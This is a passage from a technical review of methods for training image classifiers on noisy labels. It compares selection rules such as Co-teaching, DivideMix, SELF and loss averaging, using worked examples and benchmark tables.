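Patel and Sastry report that the rule kept about 80% of the data under structured noise, which is hard to explain. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at most half of a group can lie one standard deviation or more above its mean, unless all the values are equal, so the rule should keep at most about half the data. Anyone who reimplements it should count the examples it keeps.

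The rule also needs several examples of each label in a batch. If only one image is labelled "cat", the threshold equals that image's own probability, so the image always passes. With 101 equally common classes and batches of 128, about 28% of examples would be the only one in their batch with their label. Patel and Sastry report good preliminary results on a dataset with 101 classes, but say the case needs more study.

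### A quota for each class

A single cutoff for all the examples can keep far more of one class than another, and in extreme cases lose a class entirely. Gui and colleagues therefore rank the examples within each given label and set a quota for each. If η_i is the share of wrong labels among examples labelled i, they first limit the share kept to

prop(i) = max{1 − (1 + β)η_i, (1 − β)(1 − η_i)}.

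With β = 0, this is the clean share, 1 − η_i. The default of β = 0.2 keeps less, to leave room for error in the noise estimate. At 40% noise, for instance, it keeps 52% instead of 60%, and the estimate can be as low as 33.3% before the quota exceeds the number of clean examples.

The second step balances the classes. Let n_i be the number of examples labelled i, and p_i the true share of class i in the data. The largest selection that matches the true class shares exactly has m = min_i {prop(i) × n_i / p_i} examples. Since this may waste many good labels in the cleaner classes, a parameter γ of at least 1 relaxes it:

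num(i) = min{γ × p_i × m, prop(i) × n_i}.

The table applies this to 40% structured noise on CIFAR-10, assuming 1,000 images of each true class. The last column uses the recommended γ, halfway between 1 and the value at which the balancing has no effect.

| Given label | Images with this label | Wrong labels | Kept without balancing | Kept with exact balance (γ = 1) | Kept with recommended γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
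| frog | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 520 | 760 |
| automobile | 1,400 | 28.6% | 920 | 520 | 760 |
| truck | 600 | 0% | 600 | 520 | 600 |
| cat | 1,000 | 40% | 520 | 520 | 520 |

Without balancing, the network would train on almost twice as many frogs as cats. In Gui and colleagues' experiment with this noise, test accuracy at the last epoch was 85.69% without balancing, 90.34% with exact balance and 90.63% with the recommended setting.

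However, the quota requires a noise rate for each given label and the true class shares, which is more information than any of the other rules need. On WebVision, a set of images from web searches, Gui and colleagues knew only that about 20% of the labels were wrong, so they kept 76% of every class. The best β also depends on the type of noise. Under 40% pairwise noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose steadily from 85.23% at β = 0 to 90.77% at β = 0.3, but under 40% structured noise it peaked at β = 0.2.

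### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose the network wrongly keeps a cat labelled "dog". Training on this example lowers its loss, which makes the network more likely to keep it in the next round. If the network rejects a clean example, training doesn't directly lower that example's loss. Early mistakes therefore reinforce themselves, a problem known as confirmation bias or error accumulation.

Researchers began to tackle this by adding a second network. In *MentorNet* (2017), that network learns a curriculum, a rule for which examples the main network should train on and when. Without clean data to learn from, MentorNet uses a predefined curriculum, such as the small-loss threshold of self-paced learning. Han and colleagues point out that this version has the same weakness as a network that selects its own training examples.

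Co-teaching, the method Han and colleagues proposed, trains two networks from different random weights, and each picks small-loss examples for the other. The networks make different mistakes, so a wrong label that one has started to memorise may still have a high loss in the other. An older method, Decoupling, also uses two networks but trains them only on examples where their predictions differ. Han and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, averaging test accuracy over the last ten epochs.

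| Method | Pairwise, 45% | Symmetric, 50% | Symmetric, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 49.50% | 48.87% | 76.25% |
| Decoupling | 48.80% | 51.49% | 80.44% |
| MentorNet, self-paced | 58.14% | 71.10% | 80.76% |
| Co-teaching | 72.62% | 74.02% | 82.32% |

The exchange between networks helped most under pairwise noise, where the ranking is least reliable. Decoupling did little at high noise because disagreement does not identify clean labels. The share of clean labels among the examples it selected was about the same as in the full training set.

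Of the later methods, Co-teaching+ tries to keep the two networks different by selecting small-loss examples only from those on which the networks disagree. Patel and Sastry found that this left only about 3,000 examples per epoch after the first few epochs, with poor precision and recall. JoCoR instead encourages the networks to agree by adding a penalty for differing predictions to the classification loss, and it selects examples for which the total is small. When Gui and colleagues made JoCoR and Co-teaching keep the same share of examples, JoCoR had slightly higher precision in most settings, such as 82.73% against 81.36% under 40% pairwise noise on CIFAR-10. At 90% uniform noise, however, JoCoR's precision was only 20.29%, against 32.68% for Co-teaching.

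The two networks in DivideMix also exchange selections, each using its fitted curves to divide the data for the other. On CIFAR-100 with 90% noise, Li and colleagues report accuracy over the last ten epochs of 31.0% for the full method and 27.2% when a single network selected for itself. Part of that difference arises because the full method also averages the two networks' predictions at test time. When only one of the two jointly trained networks made the predictions, accuracy was 29.2%, so the exchange accounts for about two points of the difference. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, it accounts for less than half a point.

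### Delaying the selection

Training two networks takes roughly twice as much computation as training one. *Jump-teaching* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to get a similar benefit from a single network. The method stores a yes-or-no flag for each example, marking whether to train on it. For each batch, the network computes new flags but selects examples using the flags from the previous epoch. It then saves the new flags for the next epoch, so each selection comes from an earlier version of the network.

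Ji and colleagues support the idea by counting how often an error can feed into the next selection. A network that selects for itself in every batch has one chain of errors, with 78,200 links over 200 epochs of 391 batches. Two networks split this into two chains of 39,100 links each. With delayed flags, they argue, each example has its own chain of only 100 links, half the number of epochs. I would treat this count as an intuition rather than a bound, because all the examples share the same weights and an error on one can affect the others.

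They also show that one network's selections in different epochs overlap less than two networks' selections in the same epoch. This is weak evidence on its own, since random selections would overlap even less. Comparing accuracy with and without delayed flags is more informative. With small-loss selection at 50% symmetric noise, the delay raised accuracy from 59.94% to 69.26% on CIFAR-10, but only from 35.25% to 36.15% on CIFAR-100. In a single-network version of DivideMix, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.3% at 90% noise but made little difference at lower noise rates, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by a point at 80% noise.

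The complete method does better than these figures, reaching 92.2% on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise, but it also uses a new score. It assigns each class a string of bits, trains an extra output to predict them, and keeps a label if the losses on the separate bits are nearly equal or if the label passes the agreement criterion. The savings in time and memory are clearer than the gain in accuracy. The method processes 4,070 images per second, compared with 4,160 for ordinary training and 1,810 for Co-teaching, and needs less than half of Co-teaching's memory.

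### Using rejected examples without their labels

The simplest option is to discard the rejected examples. This loses little data when few labels are wrong, but at 80% noise even a perfect selection leaves only 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Only the labels of the other images are wrong, so semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples, can still use the images.

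Nguyen and colleagues still train on the images whose labels failed the filter. They use a second copy of the network, the "mean teacher", whose weights are a running average of the first copy's weights, and a consistency loss that pushes the two copies to give similar outputs on every image. They compared this with removing the rejected images completely.

| Dataset and noise | Rejected images removed | Rejected images used without labels |
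|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 59.98% | 69.91% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 68.99% | 71.98% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 35.53% | 42.09% |

The unlabelled images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by ten points at 80% noise but hardly at all at 40%. Filtering was still needed, since a mean teacher trained on all the labels without it reached only 52.5% at 80% noise. Part of the ten-point gain may come from better filtering, because the network trained in one round filters the labels for the next.

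DivideMix uses a semi-supervised method called MixMatch, which estimates a label for each unlabelled image by averaging predictions over altered copies of the image, such as shifted or mirrored ones. DivideMix also averages over both networks. It then sharpens the estimate by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Finally, MixMatch blends random pairs of images and their labels and trains on the blends.

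Li and colleagues also soften the labels of the examples they keep. If an example has a probability w of being clean, its training target is w times the given label plus 1 − w times the network's prediction. If the example above, with w = 0.56, is labelled "dog" but the network predicts 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck, the target becomes 0.65 for dog, 0.31 for cat and 0.04 for truck, before sharpening. Under 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, leaving out this step reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 86.3%.

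### Better accuracy without better selection

Gains from such additions are easy to mistake for better selection. Gui and colleagues provide the clearest case because they trained two versions on the same selected examples. One discards the remaining examples, and the other uses them as unlabelled data in a weighted form of MixMatch. The table gives test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

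| Dataset and noise | Rest discarded | Rest used through MixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 10% | 93.32% | 94.15% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 70% | 82.21% | 91.51% |
| CIFAR-10, pairwise 40% | 86.73% | 89.27% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 80% | 38.32% | 49.58% |
| CIFAR-100, pairwise 40% | 53.62% | 54.34% |

Selection precision and recall are identical in the two columns, so none of the improvement comes from picking better labels. At 70% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the version with MixMatch beats JoCoR's 79.57% by 12 points, while the version without it leads by less than three. Most of the 12-point lead therefore comes from MixMatch, not the selection rule. When both methods kept the same share of examples, their precision differed by only about two points (88.38% against 86.47%).

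The same caution applies to DivideMix. Li and colleagues set the weight of the loss on unlabelled examples to zero for 20% symmetric and 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, and for Clothing1M. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the rejected images, which DivideMix treats as unlabelled, still affected training because the method blended them into the kept ones and included them in a penalty that keeps the network's average prediction balanced across the classes. The gains over earlier methods in those settings may come from selection, blending, softened labels, this penalty or averaging two networks, and final accuracy does not show how much each contributed.

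### Relabelling

A third option is to relabel the rejected examples, usually with the network's own top predictions. This recovers more information than leaving them unlabelled, but when a prediction is wrong, the new label is wrong too, and further training reinforces the network's error.

Moturu and colleagues limit this risk by relabelling only the most suspicious examples. Each example has a trust value α between 0 and 1, and its training target is α times the given label plus 1 − α times the network's prediction. Apart from a small constant pull downwards, α rises when the loss on the given label is below the entropy of the prediction and falls when the loss is above it. In the cat photograph with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 0.83. A label of "cat" has a loss of 0.41, so α rises, while a label of "dog" has a loss of 1.41, so α falls. After warm-up, the method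 fits three curves to the trust values and relabels only the group with the lowest mean. For those examples, it trains the network on its own full set of predicted probabilities for five epochs, then on its top prediction alone.

In tests on ten medical image datasets with symmetric noise, relabelling improved accuracy at the last epoch by 8 to 32 points when the noise rate was 50%. At the best epoch of each run, accuracy with and without relabelling differed by less than a quarter of a point on five of the ten datasets. On those five, relabelling mainly prevented the later decline, which stopping at the right moment would also have avoided. But choosing that moment requires reliable held-out labels, which are expensive in medicine.

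Relabelling cannot help when an image's true class is missing from the list. Sun and colleagues try to detect such images by comparing the predictions for two altered copies of each one. If the predictions differ strongly, they assume that the image belongs to no listed class and use negative learning, which teaches the network what the image is not. For example, the network can learn that a fox is not a truck even if the dataset has no fox class. They train on the other rejected images using a set of candidate labels for each instead of a single guess.

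## Why agreement at a single epoch is unreliable

The network's top prediction for a mislabelled image can change from one epoch to the next, and even between two batches of the same epoch, so the result of the agreement criterion depends on when we check it. Some of this change is a slow drift towards the wrong label as the network memorises it. The rest is back-and-forth fluctuation, which a single-epoch criterion samples at an arbitrary point.

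### Two opposing pulls

Nguyen and colleagues, whose method SELF filters labels by agreement, explain why a network's prediction for a mislabelled image can switch back and forth during training. Their example is a cat image that an annotator has labelled "tiger". Training on other cat images moves the network towards predicting "cat" for this image, and training on the image itself moves it back towards "tiger".

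The linear model with four examples from the first section behaves the same way. All four images show cats, but the fourth is labelled "tiger". The model's output on an image is the sum of a weight shared by all four images and a weight private to that image. The target is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "tiger", and the sign of the output gives the predicted label. Suppose we train on one image at a time, always in the same order, with the mislabelled image last. Each update adds a quarter of the remaining error to each of the two weights, the shared one and the image's private one. The table gives the output on the mislabelled image.

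| Pass over the data | Just before its own update | Just after its own update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 (cat) | −0.21 (tiger) |
| 2 | 0.16 (cat) | −0.42 (tiger) |
| 3 | −0.17 (tiger) | −0.58 (tiger) |

In the first two passes, the agreement criterion rejects the wrong label if we check just before the update and keeps it if we check just after. By the third pass the model has memorised the label, so the criterion keeps it either way. The values before the update drift from 0.58 to −0.17.

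The same instability affects relabelling. *SELC* (Lu and He, 2022) describes an image of a bird, labelled "airplane", for which the model's prediction alternates between the two classes. A method that replaces labels with the latest epoch's prediction will sometimes correct this label to "bird" and sometimes leave it wrong.

### Batch order, learning rate and augmentation

If the mislabelled image comes first in each pass instead of last, its output at the end of the first pass is 0.22 rather than −0.21. The agreement test therefore gives the opposite result, even though the data and the number of updates are the same. Training normally reshuffles the data every epoch, so when an epoch ends, the network may have last trained on a given image one batch ago or almost a whole epoch ago.

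An experiment on CIFAR-10 shows that training on other examples is enough to change a real network's predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) split 10,000 random training images into two halves and trained on one half at a time, switching every 20 epochs. Both halves came from the same distribution, yet the network forgot some of what it had learned about one half while it trained on the other. Ordinary batches are much smaller and alternate much faster, but Toneva and colleagues suggest treating each one as a small task.

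When small-loss selection ranks examples within a batch, an example near the cutoff can also pass in one batch and fail in the next because the other examples have changed, even if the network has not. Sun and colleagues raise a related objection, that batches contain different shares of wrong labels. The agreement criterion avoids this problem because it compares classes within one example.

The learning rate sets the size of each step. In the linear model, an update on an image moves the output for that image by half the remaining error. With a step a tenth as large, it would move by only a twentieth. Many training schedules cut the rate during the run. Gui and colleagues, for example, started at 0.2 and divided the rate by ten after epochs 40 and 80. Predictions should therefore fluctuate less in late training, but this doesn't make them more reliable, because by then the network may have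 learned the wrong label.

Augmentation also changes the input between epochs. In the same experiments, each 32-by-32 training image was randomly flipped horizontally and randomly cropped from a version padded by four pixels on every side. The 9 × 9 possible crops and two orientations give 162 versions of every image. Predictions recorded during training are therefore usually made on a different version in each epoch.

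Yi and Huang (2021), in *Transform consistency for learning with noisy labels*, compared a network's predictions for CIFAR-10 images and their mirror images. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k), which is zero when the two sets of predicted probabilities, p and q, are equal. The divergence was much larger for mislabelled images than for clean ones, under both 50% symmetric and 40% asymmetric label noise.

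This shows that predictions for mislabelled images are more sensitive to the version, but not how often the verdict changes. With two classes, a fall in the probability of "tiger" from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the verdict, although the divergence is only 0.08. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a larger divergence, 0.18, but the verdict stays the same.

### Losses that jump between epochs

Gui and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise of three kinds (uniform, pairwise and structured). They randomly picked pairs of one clean and one mislabelled image with the same given label, and plotted each image's loss at every epoch and its running mean since the start of training. The loss fluctuated widely between epochs, but the clean image's running mean stayed below the mislabelled one's. They attribute the fluctuations to stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches, but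 don't separate the effects of batch order, learning rate and augmentation.

Plots of a few pairs illustrate the problem, but they don't show how often a single epoch would rank a pair wrongly across the dataset. The precision of the resulting selections is more informative. On CIFAR-100 with uniform noise, Gui and colleagues compared selection by mean loss with Co-teaching and JoCoR, which both use current losses. All three kept the same share of examples.

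| Noise | Mean loss | Co-teaching | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.01% | 96.30% | 96.64% |
| 60% | 87.87% | 85.37% | 86.70% |
| 80% | 65.11% | 33.38% | 40.78% |

Mean loss was slightly better than Co-teaching and JoCoR at 20% noise and far better at 80%. Averaging may not explain the whole gap at 80%, though. Co-teaching and JoCoR train on their own selections from early on, so their mistakes can build up, while the mean-loss method trains on all the data before it selects anything.

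Unstable losses also make selection methods reject clean examples. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows a clean digit from a noisy version of MNIST whose loss was too high in the first two epochs for the network to select it. Its mean loss over several epochs would have been low enough. This is again a single illustration, but it comes from early in training, when selection methods make their first choices.

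### Forgetting events

Toneva and colleagues studied predictions rather than losses, so their results are more relevant to the agreement criterion. They count a forgetting event whenever the network predicts an example's given label at one point and a different label at the next. For a mislabelled example, "forgetting" therefore means that the network switches from the wrong label to another, often back to the true one.

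A forgetting event is defined over consecutive updates, but checking every example after every update would take too much computation. Each example was instead checked only when it came up in a batch, just before the model trained on it, so the counts are lower bounds. A fluctuation event is slightly broader because the misclassification can come at any later epoch, not only at the next check. On the same record of predictions, an example has at least one fluctuation event if and only if it has at least one forgetting event, though the counts can differ.

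A training example is "unforgettable" if the network learns it at some point and never misclassifies it afterward. With the original labels, 15,628 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (31.3%) were unforgettable in all five training runs. On MNIST, the share was 91.7%. So even with nearly perfect labels, most CIFAR-10 images were either forgotten or never learned in at least one run. A disagreement between the network's prediction and the label at one epoch is therefore weak evidence that the label is wrong, especially on harder data.

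Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The most frequently forgotten examples were mislabelled, and none of the mislabelled examples were unforgettable. The same images were forgotten much less often in a run with their original labels. Because the images are the same in both runs, the extra forgetting comes from the labels and not from differences in image difficulty.

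They also checked whether forgetting might be an accident of random updates. When they shuffled the gradients, which kept the updates similar in size but unrelated to the data, the network forgot examples at most twice and usually less than once. In ordinary training, when examples that were forgotten more often were misclassified, they tended to have a larger gap between the score of the given label and the highest competing score (rank correlation −0.74, where a more negative margin means a clearer mistake). This suggests that forgetting events were not just near-ties between two classes.

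Wei, Sun and colleagues, in *Self-Filtering*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. After 100 epochs, the distributions of fluctuation-event counts for clean and mislabelled examples overlapped little. Their method uses this difference to select examples. The next section compares it with other history-based rules.

Clean examples also fluctuate, and rejecting them can reduce test accuracy. When Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 images with the fewest forgetting events, test accuracy hardly changed. When they removed groups of 5,000 images, accuracy mostly fell further the more often the network had forgotten those images. The harm shrank again only for the most forgotten images, perhaps because some of them have wrong labels. The clean examples that a single-epoch criterion is most likely to reject are therefore often among the most useful.

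Researchers differ somewhat on which predictions become unstable and when. Nguyen and colleagues expect steady predictions on clean examples and oscillation on mislabelled ones before the network overfits. Lu and He say that predictions on clean examples also oscillate strongly once the network starts to memorise wrong labels. In their plots for CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, the share of clean examples that the network predicts correctly rises during training. This share can rise steadily even while individual predictions switch between right and wrong, so the plots don't show whether predictions on clean examples oscillate.

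### What five epochs could add

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 examples are clean and 4,000 are mislabelled. Suppose also that, at any epoch, the network's prediction matches the given label for 90% of the clean examples and 30% of the mislabelled ones. Selecting the examples that match at a single epoch keeps 5,400 clean and 1,200 mislabelled examples, so the precision is 5,400/6,600 = 0.82 and the recall is 0.90.

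Now suppose we record five epochs and treat them as independent, so that an example's verdict at one epoch tells us nothing about its verdict at another. If the probability of agreement is p, the probability of at least three agreements in five is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If an example's label agrees with the model's prediction with probability p at each epoch, independently of the other epochs, the probability of agreement in at least three of five epochs is 0.991 for p = 0.9 and 0.163 for p = 0.3. The probability of agreement in all five is p⁵, which is 0.590 for p = 0.9 and 0.002 for p = 0.3.

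| Rule | Clean kept | Mislabelled kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at one epoch | 5,400 | 1,200 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Agreement at three or more of five | 5,949 | 652 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Agreement at all five | 3,543 | 10 | 0.997 | 0.59 |

The majority rule improves both precision and recall. Requiring agreement at all five epochs removes almost every wrong label, but it also discards 41% of the clean examples. The better rule depends on how much data we can do without.

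When a rule selects afresh at every epoch, its precision at any one epoch doesn't show how many mislabelled examples it lets through over several epochs. Only 30% of the mislabelled examples pass at a given epoch, but 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% pass at least once in five epochs. The network would therefore train on most of the wrong labels at some point, although less often than without selection.

Voting helps here because the network's predictions match wrong labels less than half the time. If memorisation raises that rate from 30% to 60%, selecting by agreement at a single epoch gives a precision of 0.692, while a majority vote over five epochs gives 0.685. Voting favours the label the network predicts most often, which late in training may be the wrong one.

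### Why real epochs add less

Consecutive epochs depend on each other, because each starts from the network the previous one produced. Xia and colleagues treat an example's losses as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. This is a simplification, because two sets of weights can give an example the same loss now and different losses later, but it allows for dependence between epochs. One of their bounds on the error of an averaged loss grows with the square root of the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the process's state barely depends on where it started.

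To add dependence to the example above, suppose that the verdict stays the same over all five epochs for half of the clean examples and half of the mislabelled ones. The other examples behave as before, and the overall agreement rates are still 90% and 30%.

| Rule | Precision, independent epochs | Precision, half the verdicts fixed | Recall, independent epochs | Recall, half the verdicts fixed |
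|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more of five | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| All five | 0.997 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The majority rule's precision advantage over a single epoch shrinks by about half. The stricter rule is affected more, because it now keeps about 605 mislabelled examples instead of 10. The network agrees with the wrong label at every epoch for almost all of these examples, so no vote over these epochs can remove them.

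If verdicts at any two epochs have correlation r, their average over n epochs varies as much as an average over n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. In the example, r is 0.5, so five epochs are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to just under two. Epochs further apart should be less correlated, but spreading them over a longer run includes early networks that have learned little and late ones that have memorised wrong labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) also argues that early instability has too much influence on short records.

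Training several networks separately would not remove the correlation either. When Toneva and colleagues repeated training with ten random seeds, the number of forgetting events per example had an average correlation of 89.2% between runs. An example's instability therefore depends largely on the example and its surroundings in the dataset, not only on chance during one run.

Selection makes the checks at different epochs more correlated, through the error accumulation described earlier. In the linear model, the output on the mislabelled image is −0.21 at the end of the first pass. If we keep the label, the output falls to −0.42 and then −0.58 in the next two passes, and the label passes every later check. If we had checked just before the image's update instead, the output would have been 0.58 and we would have rejected the label. Without further training on that image, the output would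 be 0.16 and 0.24 at the end of the next two passes, and the label would fail every later check. In either case, three matching results would look like strong evidence, although the first result determined the other two.

### How SELF uses several epochs

SELF averages both the network and its predictions. The averaged network is the mean teacher described earlier, and the ordinary network behind it is the student. The method works in rounds:

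1. Train the student on all the given labels, with the consistency loss between the two networks, and update the teacher after every step. Stop when accuracy on held-out data has not improved for 50 epochs, or after 300 epochs, and keep the best teacher.
2. Update a moving average of the predicted probabilities for every training image.
3. Compare each image's original label with the class that has the highest average probability. Keep the label if they match.
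4. Remove the other labels, but keep their images for the consistency loss. Continue training from the best network so far.
5. Return to step 2 with the full set of original labels. Stop when held-out accuracy no longer improves.

On ImageNet, where one photograph may contain several objects, Nguyen and colleagues relax the test in step 3 and keep a label if it is among the five most probable classes.

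The moving average in step 2 is

z̄_j = α z̄_{j−1} + (1 − α) ẑ_j,

where ẑ_j is the latest set of predicted probabilities, z̄_{j−1} is the previous average, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The average starts at zero. As Lu and He write out for the same formula in their own method, the prediction from epoch j has a weight of (1 − α)α^(k−j) in the average at epoch k. With α = 0.9, the latest prediction has a weight of 0.10, the one before it 0.09, and the latest five together 0.41.

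Suppose the network alternates between "cat" and "tiger" for the mislabelled cat. With α = 0.8, the average develops as follows. (The table rescales the averages to sum to one over the two classes, which doesn't change the verdict.)

| Epoch | Probability of "tiger" | Verdict from this epoch | Average probability of "tiger" | Verdict from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | reject | 0.30 | reject |
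| 2 | 0.60 | keep | 0.47 | reject |
| 3 | 0.20 | reject | 0.36 | reject |
| 4 | 0.55 | keep | 0.42 | reject |

Selecting by the average prediction rejects the wrong label at every epoch, while selecting by each epoch's prediction alone would keep it twice. The average also uses more information than a vote, since a narrow prediction of 0.55 counts for less than a confident one of 0.20.

Averaging also delays the response to a lasting change in the network's predictions. If the probability of "tiger" has long been 0.2, then rises to 0.9 and stays there, the average takes six epochs to cross one half with α = 0.9 and 56 with α = 0.99. This delay helps when the network starts to memorise a wrong label, but it also postpones the selection of a clean, hard example that the network has only just learned. Nguyen and colleagues don't report which α they used.

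Their paper is also inconsistent about how often the average changes. In the text, it accumulates predictions over training epochs, but in the pseudocode it changes once per filtering round, using the best network from the previous round. In the pseudocode version, the average at the first filtering step is 1 − α times a single prediction, so it selects the same examples as checking whether that prediction agrees with the label. At the second step, it combines only two predictions, with weights of 47% and 53% if α is 0.9.

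An earlier version of the SELF paper, *Robust Learning under Label Noise with Iterative Noise-Filtering* (Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues, 2019), supports the reading in the text. It suggests storing the predictions during training, so that filtering needs no extra pass over the data. Anyone who reimplements SELF has to choose between these versions, and the choice determines whether the first filtering step uses predictions from earlier epochs.

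### What averaging the predictions added

Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of SELF separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with uniform noise. The table gives test accuracy.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.20% | 41.37% | 53.18% | 19.92% |
| Filtering alone | 87.35% | 49.58% | 61.40% | 23.42% |
| Averaged network alone | 93.70% | 52.50% | 65.85% | 26.31% |
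| Averaged network and filtering | 93.77% | 57.40% | 71.69% | 38.61% |
| The same with averaged predictions (full SELF) | 93.70% | 69.91% | 71.98% | 42.09% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of averaging predictions. At 80% noise, averaging raised accuracy by 12.51 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.48 points on CIFAR-100. At 40% noise, it lowered accuracy by 0.07 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.29 points on CIFAR-100. The differences at 40% noise are too small to interpret because the table doesn't show how much results varied between repeated runs.

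Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to stronger fluctuations at 80% noise, which make the predictions from any single epoch unreliable for filtering. The earlier calculation suggests another reason. Even if the model's predictions match the labels of 90% of clean examples and 30% of mislabelled ones at both noise levels, requiring agreement in a majority of five independent epochs raises precision from 0.92 to 0.96 at 20% noise, but from 0.43 to 0.60 at 80%. When most labels are wrong, mislabelled examples make up a larger share of what a single epoch keeps, so removing the same fraction of them raises precision more. The experiment measured only test accuracy, so we cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

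The comparison also starts from a network that already averages its weights over many updates. Averaging its predictions might therefore add less than it would for an ordinary network, whose predictions are less stable. The table doesn't test this, because it has no version that averages predictions without also averaging weights.

The table gives 93.70% for the averaged network alone on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, but another table in the same paper gives 90.4%. Filtering added almost nothing in that setting if the first figure is correct, and more than three points if the second is. The discrepancy doesn't change the measured effect of averaging predictions, because both rows in that comparison include the averaged network and filtering.

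## Choosing a rule that uses an example's training history

A history-based rule uses results from several epochs to classify each label as clean or noisy. Some rules record the loss, while others record only whether the prediction matched the label. Rules also differ in whether they take the order of the epochs into account. Two rules can therefore classify the same label differently from the same training run.

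### Five records of agreement

The table shows five training examples over five epochs. A 1 means the network's top prediction matched the given label at that epoch, and a 0 means it did not.

| Example | Record | Last epoch agrees | Majority agrees | Two agreements in a row | No fluctuation event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 1 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| B | 0 0 0 0 0 | reject | reject | reject | keep |
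| C | 0 1 0 1 0 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| D | 0 0 1 1 1 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| E | 1 1 1 0 0 | reject | keep | keep | reject |

In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) wait for the network to predict an example's given label at consecutive epochs. Wei and colleagues reject an example if the network predicts its given label at one epoch and a different label at any later epoch in the window.

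The rules give different results for B and E. The network predicted E's label three times and then stopped, so E could be a mislabelled image or a clean one that the network forgot. A majority vote ignores the order of the epochs, so it treats E the same as D, whose label the network learned late and kept.

B is the more worrying case. The network never predicted its label, which is strong evidence that the label is wrong, yet the fluctuation rule as printed keeps B because the prediction never changed from matching the label to not matching it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, raise the same objection to forgetting events. They note that early in training, a network often predicts the true class of an easy mislabelled image at every epoch, so the image's count of forgetting events stays at zero.

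A short window makes this worse. Over the last three epochs, E's record is 1 0 0, and the fluctuation rule rejects it. If the network disagrees with the label again at the next epoch, the last three entries become 0 0 0 and the rule accepts E again. Also requiring agreement at the latest epoch would fix both problems, and the rule would then select only A and D from the table.

### Averaging the loss

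The simplest rule that uses losses takes their plain average. Gui and colleagues train on all the data for E epochs, compute every example's loss ℓ_t after each epoch t, and rank the examples within each given label by

mean loss = (1/E) × (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_E).

Every epoch has the same weight, unlike in SELF's moving average, which gives recent epochs more weight. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, E is 200. The method then trains on the selected examples with the same schedule, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary training. It also needs a pass over the data after each epoch to compute the losses. In the version with MixMatch, the mean loss also sets each kept example's weight. Within each given label, the weight falls from 1 for the lowest mean loss to 0.7 for the highest.

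Gui and colleagues also ranked all the examples together by mean loss, to test the effect of averaging separately from that of ranking within labels. The table extends the earlier precision comparison with Co-teaching and JoCoR to more types of noise, again with equal keep rates.

| Data and noise | Clean share of all labels | Co-teaching | JoCoR | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | 55% | 92.25% | 93.14% | 94.59% |
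| CIFAR-10, uniform 90% | 19% | 32.68% | 20.29% | 46.72% |
| CIFAR-10, structured 40% | 80% | 90.58% | 91.69% | 91.98% |
| CIFAR-100, pairwise 20% | 80% | 86.73% | 88.39% | 89.72% |
| CIFAR-100, pairwise 40% | 60% | 65.21% | 67.71% | 68.77% |

Mean loss performs best in every row, but it beats JoCoR by a large margin only under extreme uniform noise, as was also true on CIFAR-100. Under 40% pairwise noise on CIFAR-100, it is only nine points better than random selection. The training procedures differ, as noted in the previous section, so the largest leads can't be attributed to averaging alone.

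Xia and colleagues ran a cleaner test by putting a plain average of recent losses into Co-teaching and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Across five types of noise at rates of 20% and 40%, test accuracy rose by an average of 0.5 points on MNIST and 0.4 points on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures. These gains are modest, but the test didn't cover the extreme noise rates at which mean loss had its largest lead.

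### Giving rarely selected examples another chance

Xia and colleagues address two weaknesses of a plain average of losses. One unusually high loss can dominate the average, and an example that the network has not trained on tends to keep a high loss whether or not its label is right.

Replacing each loss ℓ with ln(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2) before averaging limits the effect of outliers. Suppose one image has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 5.0, 0.2 and 0.3 over five epochs, and another has a loss of 0.9 every time. The plain averages are 1.20 and 0.90, so the second image ranks as more likely to be clean. After the transformation, the averages are 0.78 and 0.84, and the first image ranks higher.

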